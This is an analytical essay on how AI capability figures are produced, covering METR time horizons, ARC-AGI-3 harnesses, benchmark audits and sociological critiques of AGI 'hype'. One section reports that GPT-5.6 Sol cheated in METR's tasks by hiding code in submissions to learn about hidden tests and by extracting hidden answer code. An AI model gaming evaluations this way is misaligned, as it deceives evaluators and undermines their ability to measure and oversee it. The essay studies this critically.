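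If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon should be twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error varies with the length of the task. Such an error could have arisen if METR recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, matches Anthropic's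 Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

ECI points have no natural meaning, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the recent estimates. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the rule comes from models METR had already tested.

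The steepest rise was on ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June, scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. These scores are comparable because they all come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. They show rapid progress on one kind of game, but they can't show on their own how much of it came from a general improvement in learning and how much from training on similar puzzles.

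### Missiles, gravitational waves and good tests

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people in the United States came to believe figures for nuclear missile accuracy. The usual figure, the circular error probable, is the radius within which half the warheads should land. Like a 50% time horizon, it reduces a pattern of successes and failures to one number.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie describes how the Air Force fired test missiles from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. In a war with the Soviet Union, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics, some of whom preferred bombers, argued that gravity varied along the untested route and could throw the missiles off course. Missile engineers replied that they understood these effects and could correct for them, but neither side could settle the dispute by firing a missile along the wartime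 route.

MacKenzie also noticed a pattern in who doubted the figures. The people who produced them knew the difficulties and had doubts, as did outsiders who were hostile to the programme or committed to a rival weapon. People who supported the programme and used its figures, but had no part in producing them, were the most confident. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because uncertainty was lowest in this middle group.

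Trevor Pinch argued more generally, in a 1993 article on the sociology of testing, that people can learn from a test how a machine will perform in use only if they judge that the test resembles use in the ways that matter. Every test differs from use in some way, so a critic can always point to a difference and a defender can always call it unimportant. The test result can't show who is right, though other evidence might. The missile engineers, for example, could study the earth's gravity separately.

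Harry Collins identified a harder problem in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, but other physicists built detectors and found nothing. The physicists couldn't tell which detectors were good without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circular dependence between a test and its result the "experimenter's regress". He thought the physicists escaped it partly through social judgements, such as whom they considered competent.

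The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed, arguing that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. Weber's analysis contained a programming error. He had also reported matching signals from two detectors, but a mistake about time zones meant he was comparing recordings made about four hours apart. A physicist could recognise these as mistakes without first deciding whether the waves existed.

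Collins did not think every experiment leads to the regress. He had also studied scientists trying to build a new type of laser, who knew theirs worked when the beam made concrete smoke. Some AI results are like the laser. People can tell that a program runs, or that a proof passes an automatic checker, without first agreeing on how capable the model is. General intelligence is more like Weber's waves, because people disagree both about whether a model has it and about which test would detect it.

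### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%

OpenAI's researchers came close to the regress in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled them because, by their account, the model had solved long-standing mathematical problems and beaten a Pokémon game. They began to doubt the test. If they had rejected it only because the score was lower than they expected, they would have been judging the test by its result.

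Instead, they examined the harness. After each move, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves with brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material, a feature called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this outcome, but other people can check its description of the harness, as they could check Weber's clocks.

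ARC Prize tested Astra in September with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The foundation uses it to compare companies fairly, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and allows compaction. ARC Prize uses it to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $18,817.

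The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

The Adapter's memory arguably brings the test closer to the conditions people played under. Business Standard compares it to a person remembering what they have just tried, and the human players didn't forget their thoughts after every move. This is a good reason to use the Adapter when comparing Astra with people, but a weaker one when comparing it with models whose developers provide different memory features. ARC Prize also reports on a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. It wrote a maze solver for one game and then added code to predict the movements of patrolling guards. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined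 performance of the model and its tools.

Astra scored much higher than Sol with both harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Both of Astra's scores were records when ARC Prize published them, and ARC Prize's caveat about closed puzzles applies to both.

The claim that Astra matched people depends much more on the harness. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quoted in its launch post, said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The evidence was that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, a result that came from the Adapter.

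Many people heard only that the score had risen from 7.8% to 99.9%, but those two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. ARC Prize, which produced the figures, had stated the conditions, but other people left them out when they repeated the result. This pattern resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough.

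Selective reporting is a separate problem from the choice of harness. TNW also describes a Fortune investigation that found OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift just before a launch, while companies are still settling the configuration, and suggested that companies should say what changed.

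Some of OpenAI's changes helped its rivals, so the changes alone don't prove that it selected favourable results. But if a company tries ten legitimate configurations and publishes only the best result, readers will probably overestimate how well the model usually performs. ARC Prize avoided this by publishing its results for all six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours

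METR had a different problem with Sol in June 2026, because the model often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways:

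| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate is beyond METR's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the aim is to learn whether a model can do the work, since a model that copies the expected answer hasn't done it. But this scoring may understate the ability of a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly.

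Counting cheating as success can instead overstate a model's ability, because finding a hidden answer may take far less skill than the task was meant to require. It might still be the right rule for someone who wants to know whether a model can get past a company's controls. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

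METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Sol's rank also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Either of the other rules would have put Sol ahead of both.

Some conclusions hold under all three. Even the lowest interval starts at five hours, so it is reasonable to believe that Sol could complete some software tasks that take people several hours. This assumes METR caught most of the cheating, because any it missed would have counted as success. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating among the public models METR had tested with the same harness. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect this rate, so another tester might find a different one.

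METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. METR could reasonably doubt a reading of 270 hours when all the other evidence suggested a lower one. But if it uses the trend to decide which reading of Sol is plausible, it can't then use that reading as independent evidence for the trend. This is a mild form of the experimenter's regress, and testing other models that cheat less would help to avoid it.

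Readers also depend on what companies allow testers to publish. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR said their review hadn't changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns AI's contribution to AI research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. These arrangements make the conclusions harder to check, but readers can't infer from them in which direction the conclusions might be wrong.

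### From passing a test to doing useful work

OpenAI has audited SWE-bench twice. In 2024 it hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 problems from the original benchmark. They found many unclear instructions and many tests that could reject good solutions. OpenAI selected 500 better problems and called the new set SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original, which had understated what the model could do.

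By February 2026, OpenAI thought the improved version was no longer useful either. Its staff audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), about one in six of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so someone who knows only that the benchmark is flawed can't tell whether a particular score is too high or too low.

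Even a correct score doesn't settle Pinch's question of whether the test resembles actual use. METR found that software project maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the automatic tests, for reasons such as poor code quality. Passing the tests was evidence that the code did some things correctly, but maintainers also have to maintain it afterwards.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that using AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the upper figure, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as they did without AI.

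One possible explanation is that people have become the bottleneck, because they still have to review code and decide what is worth building. Some of the extra code may also have been worthless, or each release may have contained more improvements than before. The figures don't show which explanation is right, or that the models failed to write the code. But they do show that someone who measures progress by the amount of code will find a much larger gain than someone who counts finished products.

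AI companies have also begun to report how their agents perform on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

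Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap may arise because METR times skilled people who may be new to a codebase. Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. Even if the full factor of ten applied here, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long. The rest is plausibly explained by real tasks often lacking the clear instructions and automatic scoring of a test. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and if they choose harder ones as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the progress.

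The two accounts of OpenAI's agents can both be right. An agent that succeeds in nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours may be reliable only on much shorter ones. A researcher who can easily check an agent's work might accept a 50% chance of success, but someone who has to rely on it unchecked would need far more than 80%.

METR's November update included some tasks that are closer to open-ended research than coding puzzles are. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. No automatic test can decide whether an evaluation is useful, so that result depends on the staff's judgement. Testers who want realistic tasks often have to accept less certain scoring, but those tasks matter most to someone asking whether AI can replace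 researchers.

### Slezak and the discovery programs

An earlier dispute about AI and the sociology of science centered on how much people had contributed to a program's success. In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak argued in *Social Studies of Science* that computer programs had refuted the Strong Programme. His main example was BACON, a series of programs by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues that looked for simple mathematical laws in data. Given the planets' distances from the sun and how long each takes to orbit it, BACON could find Kepler's third law, which relates the two.

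Three imaginary planets illustrate the method. Their distances (D) are 1, 4 and 9, and their orbital periods (P) are 1, 8 and 27. Distance and period rise together, so the program divides one by the other, and D/P comes to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two to get D³/P². This is 1 for every planet, so the program has found a law relating distance to period.

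Because BACON had no career or political loyalties, Slezak concluded that scientific discovery doesn't need social causes. The journal published replies from several critics, including Collins. The sociologists pointed out that people had prepared the data. Kepler had to work from imperfect observations and decide which quantities mattered, whereas BACON's programmers already knew the law and gave the program the two it needed. People also had to recognise the program's output, a constant, as a law of planetary motion.

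The sociologists were right that BACON hadn't repeated everything Kepler did. Slezak's conclusion was too strong because, as Bloor had said from the start, social causes need not be the only ones. But the preparation of the data didn't show that the program had contributed nothing, because the programmers hadn't written the formula into it and its rules for combining quantities worked on other laws too. The preparation also gave no reason to doubt Kepler's law.

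The researchers could have measured how much the preparation mattered by adding irrelevant quantities or errors to the data and seeing when the program stopped finding the law. ARC Prize did something similar when it ran Astra with different harnesses. New discoveries provide another check. OpenAI says that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem about networks. If that is correct, nobody could have arranged the data to fit an answer they already knew, although people still chose the problem and built the system.

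### Why a constructed result can be true

People have to make choices to produce any test result, whether it is accurate or badly wrong, so the fact that they made choices doesn't show that the result is only an artefact of them. Weber and his critics all built detectors and decided which signals to count, and a reader who knew only that couldn't tell who was right.

To show that a result is misleading, a critic has to identify a particular choice and explain how it affected the result. The time-zone mistake explained Weber's matching signals, and OpenAI explained Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings and running the test again. Readers can investigate a specific claim, such as that the harness deleted the model's reasoning after each move. It isn't enough to say that people designed the test, because that is true of every benchmark.

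A sociologist of testing can therefore make a score more informative by finding out who chose the conditions and what they wanted to learn, and by asking which conclusions would change under different conditions. Sometimes the answer will weaken a claim, as it did for Astra's parity with people. It can also strengthen one, as it did for METR's doubling time, which barely changed when ErnestScribbler tried several ways of altering it.

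Likewise, MacKenzie showed that people had to decide whether a missile's flight to Kwajalein was enough like a flight to Moscow, but this doesn't mean that the missiles would have missed. To find that out, someone would still have had to study gravity over the Arctic.

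## The charge that studies of AGI as an imaginary dismiss capability trends

People who follow AI capabilities closely often lose patience with scholars who write about AGI as a vision, a myth or a form of hype. Their complaint combines four claims:

1. The authors say they are setting aside whether AGI is coming, but they assume that it isn't.
2. They explain believers by money, ideology or faith, and sceptics by the evidence.
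3. Their denials have aged badly as AI systems have improved.
4. They leave their readers unprepared.

An author can deserve one of these criticisms without deserving the others. For example, someone who openly argues that AGI is a fantasy isn't hiding an assumption, but she may still be wrong.

### Where the four claims come from

The first claim is older than the dispute about AGI. In *Ontological Gerrymandering* (1985), Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch examined the work of sociologists who said they would study how people came to see something as a social problem, without judging the thing itself. Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse, for example, had discussed marijuana, which American officials once called addictive and later did not. They reasoned that marijuana had stayed the same, so something else must have caused the change. But "marijuana stayed the same" is the kind of claim about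 marijuana that the sociologists had promised not to make. Woolgar and Pawluch compared this to redrawing electoral boundaries, because the analysts chose which claims to question and exempted their own.

Bruno Latour made the second complaint against his own field in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004). He wrote that critics treat whatever other people believe in as a blank screen for the believers' wishes, and then explain the believers themselves by supposedly hard facts about economics or society. The critics apply neither treatment to what they themselves believe in. The sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh raised a similar objection in 2023 to the term "TESCREAL". Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use this acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, which they regard as the ideology behind AGI. Hughes and Sennesh thought that linking people this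 way resembled a conspiracy theory. Hughes is a transhumanist, so he was also defending his own side.

The other two claims come mainly from AI research and journalism. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University and later at Anthropic, argued that researchers trying to counter hype had made misleading claims about what AI couldn't do. Some cited the failures of old systems as though the newest ones shared them. He warned that this would damage the researchers' credibility and make it harder to prepare for later advances. In March 2025 Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote that hardened sceptics were wrong about AI and were giving people a false sense of security. Casey Newton, who hosts a podcast with Roose, had published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* three months earlier.

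Bowman, Roose and Newton were writing about sceptics in general, so we have to read the studies of AGI as an imaginary to find out whether the charge fits them.

### "Deep hype" and technical feasibility

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves proposed the concept of "deep hype" in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype, in his account, focuses on a particular product or breakthrough and often ends in disappointment. Deep hype lasts longer because its promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, and nobody can check that promise now.

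He describes nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the hype about AGI going. Four are about AGI itself, namely what it is, what it will do, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five are about its effects on governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. For instance, if nobody has defined "general", a company can change its promise after a disappointment without appearing to abandon it. Warnings of catastrophe can also sustain the hype, because they make AGI seem urgent and let companies present themselves as its responsible guardians.

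Most of this analysis could be right whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. But Belsunces Gonçalves takes several positions on whether anyone can. He comes close to bracketing the question when he describes hype as "suspended between truth and falsity". He also reports a dispute, citing five works whose authors doubt that current methods can produce AGI and one whose authors think language models have already achieved it. In his abstract, however, he says outright that AGI lacks technical feasibility, and he later calls it a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". In his conclusion, he instead calls it a fiction because its feasibility is controversial.

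A controversy doesn't show that the doubters are right. He cites the five sceptical works in brackets without setting out their arguments, so a reader can't tell why he sides with them. Perhaps he means only that nobody can build AGI today, since he often calls it a "not-yet-existing" technology. That is reasonable, but the same was true of nuclear power in 1930, and it wouldn't show that anyone is promising too much.

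The definition of deep hype has a related problem. It describes the promises as both excessive and nearly impossible to verify in the present. If we can't yet tell whether a promise will come true, we can't know that it exceeds what will happen, though we may still be able to say that it goes beyond the evidence. A chief executive who claims to be certain of AGI by 2028 when the evidence supports a 20% chance is overclaiming, even if AGI arrives by then. But to show that a promise is excessive in this sense, Belsunces Gonçalves would have to say what chance the evidence supports.

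He comes closest to Woolgar and Pawluch's example when he discusses dates. He lists forecasts from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in 2011, from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in 2024, and from Altman and Demis Hassabis in 2025. He says such "shifting timelines" often reflect funding cycles and competition. But the list mostly compares different people, who might have disagreed all along. In 2011 Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he gave the same answer in 2023, although far more money was going into AI by then.

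Funding may well have influenced some of the forecasts. An analyst could test this by tracking one executive's forecasts over several years and comparing when they changed with the dates of the company's funding rounds and of new model releases. If the forecasts changed before funding rounds but not after model releases, that would be some evidence that funding influenced them. An analyst who looks only at funding assumes that no relevant technical advances occurred.

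### Authors who argue openly

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender don't claim to be neutral in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They say that "AGI" has no precise meaning and refers to no particular technology that is about to arrive. As evidence, they give incompatible definitions, including one from a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. They cite no test results, but they do say that chatbots are proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That describes how a chatbot produces text but not how much it can accomplish by producing it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted METR's software tasks, played unfamiliar games and, according to OpenAI, solved an open mathematical problem, all of which involved generating text.

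The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, offers more evidence in its 2025 account of the "mythology" around AGI. It cites a survey in which 84% of respondents thought that the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for AGI. It criticises tests such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, because they cover only clear questions with definite answers. It also cites Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who argues that such tests reward obedient students, whereas a great scientist has to challenge what she has learned. It recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the United States government spent a billion dollars without getting the AI it wanted. The institute thinks it more urgent, however, to ask whom all this attention to AGI serves.

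Mueller (2025) calls AGI an "illusion" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence*. Georgia Tech, where he works on technology policy, reports that he investigated whether AI could really pose an existential threat. He found that people couldn't agree on a definition of AGI and that society shapes how far AI can go. But the university describes AGI as an all-powerful, fully autonomous superintelligence. Someone could agree that such a superintelligence is an illusion and still expect software to match people at most cognitive work within a few years.

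Bender (2026) gives the most sweeping verdict in *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry for an Oxford encyclopedia of science, technology and society. She argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies and that nothing companies sell under that name lives up to their claims. Her argument about capabilities is mostly in a footnote. Researchers test a model on a finite set of questions and infer that it can reason. She says this inference is unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its answers, because the model may be doing something quite different from what the test designers have in mind.

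Bender is right that a score alone doesn't establish a general ability. But people can have good evidence that something works before they understand how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They knew from giving it to new patients that it often worked. Testers can similarly find out when a model fails by giving it problems it hasn't seen, changing the wording or adding irrelevant details. Bender asks for "severe" testing of this kind but gives no results from such tests on the models of 2025 or 2026.

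She also says that the systems that fold proteins, play chess, translate and answer questions are separate and purpose-built. She is right that Google DeepMind's protein-folding program is separate from its chatbot, but that chatbot can translate a letter, write a program and answer a legal question. Her description is therefore wrong about the systems that prompted most of the current talk of AGI.

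Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev come closest to following the symmetry principle in *The Stories We Govern By*. They compare three texts: one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to develop technology faster; and a statement of research philosophy by DAIR, a critic of the industry and Hanna's employer. They ask the same questions about each, including what future its authors want and how much they think people can still change. They conclude that all three groups, DAIR included, treat the future as fixed unless everyone adopts their own remedy.

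Even so, Oldenburg and Papyshev repeatedly call long-term risks "speculative" and contrast them with harms people can already observe. They want governments to concentrate on observable outcomes. Their position doesn't imply that AGI is impossible, but a danger from technology nobody has built can't meet their standard, however likely it is.

| Work | What it does with the question of whether AGI is coming | Evidence |
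|---|---|---|
| *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* | Comes close to bracketing it in some places and assumes a verdict in others | Names researchers who doubt that AGI is feasible, without giving their arguments |
| Hanna and Bender | Argue for a verdict | Conflicting definitions |
| AI Now Institute | Argues for a verdict | A survey, weaknesses of tests, a failed programme |
| Mueller | Argues for a verdict | Conflicting definitions, society's influence over AI |
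| Bender | Argues for a verdict | History of the term, the gap between scores and abilities |
| *The Stories We Govern By* | Mostly brackets it, but calls long-term risks speculative | Three texts, no test results |

The first claim is therefore largely fair to Belsunces Gonçalves and partly fair to Oldenburg and Papyshev. It doesn't apply to the other four works, whose authors state their verdicts openly. Some authors also bracket consistently, as Barkett does in her study of essays by Altman and Amodei. A scholar may argue that AGI isn't coming, as long as she doesn't present the argument as a neutral description of what other people believe. Her argument then has to meet the same standard of evidence as an engineer's argument that AGI is coming.

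### What "hype" and "myth" commit an author to

An author can also reach a verdict through word choice. Calling a claim "hype" ordinarily means that it goes beyond the facts or the evidence for them. "Myth", "illusion" and "conspiracy theory" are stronger, because they usually mean that the thing doesn't exist. Will Douglas Heaven used the last of these in the title of an article for MIT Technology Review, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025).

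Both "hype" and "myth" have neutral senses. Some researchers use "hype" for a pattern in which attention and investment rise quickly and often fall again. They can measure this by counting news articles or adding up investments, without knowing whether the technology works. Anthropologists use "myth" for a story that helps a community understand itself, and such a story may contain much truth.

One way to tell which sense an author means is to ask whether she would have to withdraw the word if AGI arrived in 2028. A researcher who had only charted the rise in investment wouldn't, because the investment would still have risen. Belsunces Gonçalves might also keep the word, because he allows that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs. Hanna and Bender would have to withdraw theirs, because they contrast what executives say about AGI with what is true "in reality", and so mean that the executives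 are wrong.

Authors make unsupported claims when they switch between the two senses of "myth". Suppose a scholar shows that AGI is a myth in the anthropologist's sense because it gives engineers a shared purpose and a story about the end of scarcity. If she then advises a parliament to ignore AGI because it is a myth, she is relying on the ordinary sense, for which she has given no evidence. Using "vision", "promise" or "forecast" instead avoids this problem, and an author who thinks the forecast is false can say so in a separate sentence.

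### How the sceptics explain themselves

The second claim, about unequal explanations, fits more of this literature. Eryk Salvaggio's *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) compares attending a conference on the dangers of AGI to attending a service for somebody else's faith. Salvaggio says he looks at technical capabilities and real applications. His account attributes the attendees' views to faith and his own to evidence. Some of them probably did have something like faith, but others may have come because they read the same test results he did and drew a different conclusion.

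Belsunces Gonçalves is similarly uneven in how he treats Altman and Gary Marcus. He describes Altman as first and foremost an investor who has spent more than half of his career in venture capital, which he says helps to explain the politics of AGI. In reporting Marcus's testimony to the United States Senate that AGI isn't close, he identifies Marcus only as a professor emeritus. Marcus has also founded AI companies, one of which Uber bought in 2016, and written books criticising the dominant approach to AI. Neither man's career makes his claims wrong, but a symmetrical account would mention both careers.

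Belsunces Gonçalves does give evidence some part in his account of the believers. He mentions a 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers reported that language models improved predictably as they grew larger, and he says that ChatGPT's success strengthened the belief. Similarly, Mueller says that computer scientists are "overwhelmed by its success", according to Georgia Tech. He means this as a criticism, but people impressed by a technology's success are responding to something the technology did.

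Salvaggio proposes a more careful social explanation in a March 2025 essay, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. He says that people who develop AGI pass through a filter that sorts believers from unbelievers, because few students train for a career they consider impossible. This is plausible. If nearly everyone at an AI company expects AGI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since many doubters would have worked elsewhere.

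Filters affect the sceptics too. A student who thinks AI is mostly marketing is more likely to join a group that studies its harms, and a professor whose methods have lost funding to large language models has a reason to hope the models will reach a limit. Anyone who discounts the opinions of company researchers because of the filter has the same reason to discount some of the agreement among sceptics.

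Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, says openly that excitement about AGI is white hot and "makes me suspicious". Excitement can be a reason for suspicion if it usually exceeds the results. But people also get excited about inventions that work, so suspicion is a reason to check the results and doesn't replace checking them.

### What the surveys say about dates

The third claim, that the denials look less credible now than when they were made, is easiest to test on a sceptical argument whose date is known. Salvaggio argued in March 2025 that there was good reason to doubt that AGI was imminent. He relied on a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute used the same result.

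That question was not about dates. The 76% would have included a researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2028, but not one who thought scaling would work, though not until 2070. To conclude from the survey that AGI isn't imminent, one must also assume that no new method will arrive soon and that companies will only keep scaling up the old ones. AI Now's figure of 84% has a similar limitation, because something can be insufficient alone and still be most of what is needed.

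Surveys that included questions about dates support Salvaggio's headline better than the survey he used. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, whereas a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the forecast was 2116. The two questions sound similar, but the answers were 69 years apart, which suggests that many respondents didn't have a firm date in mind.

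The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert's date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047.

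The expert date is later than it looks, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. For someone who holds both median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%. The chance reaches 50% only at some later date, when the conditional probability has risen to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. So more than a year after Salvaggio's essay, the median expert on this panel still didn't think that AGI was imminent.

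However, the same institute remarked in another 2026 publication, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress, based on recent benchmark results. Experts who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also be underestimating progress toward AGI, so readers have some reason to expect AGI earlier than the experts forecast. The correction should be large if the experts underestimated how quickly models gain general abilities, but small if companies became better at training models for benchmarks in particular.

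The definition of AGI matters at least as much. A July 2026 copy of the questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Many of the thousands of forecasters aren't experts, but the four-year gap between the dates comes from what each question counts as general.

Nobody has yet refuted the claim that AGI wasn't imminent in March 2025. Nineteen months later, there is still no system that all sides accept as AGI. Some more specific denials have held up less well. One of the five works that Belsunces Gonçalves cites on feasibility is a 2019 paper by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argued that machine learning could not be extended to cope with human dialogue in its full generality. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold simultaneous five-minute text conversations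 with a person and a model, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. Few readers of Landgrebe and Smith's paper in 2019 would have expected a machine to do so well, though the two could answer that five minutes of small talk isn't dialogue in its full generality.

AI Now criticized FrontierMath on the grounds that closed questions are a poor guide to scientific discovery. It never predicted that models would fail the test, so the criticism isn't refuted by the best score on the hardest problems, which rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. A better test is whether models can solve problems whose answers nobody knows, and OpenAI says that they have started to do so in mathematics. If those proofs hold up, they weaken AI Now's argument as it applies to mathematics, though curing a disease also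 takes experiments and patients.

The argument has also moved from when AGI will arrive to whether it is already here. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) responds to a commentary in *Nature* that argues it is. Salvaggio objects that the commentary's case depends on functionalism, a theory of mind on which how a system behaves matters more than what it is made of. No improvement in a model's behaviour would count against this objection, so it can't help predict what models will be able to do next year.

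### The vague target and the possible ceiling

Test scores can't confirm a claim that nobody has made precise, and this gives sceptics a strong reply to anyone who cites capability trends against them. Salvaggio illustrates the problem with a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. As they talked, the description of AGI changed from a system that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better, to one that could in some cases exceed human capabilities, which a pocket calculator already does. If a company can switch between such definitions, it can present almost any new model as a step towards AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, call one result of this vagueness the "illusion of consensus", since people who seem to share a goal may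 want quite different things.

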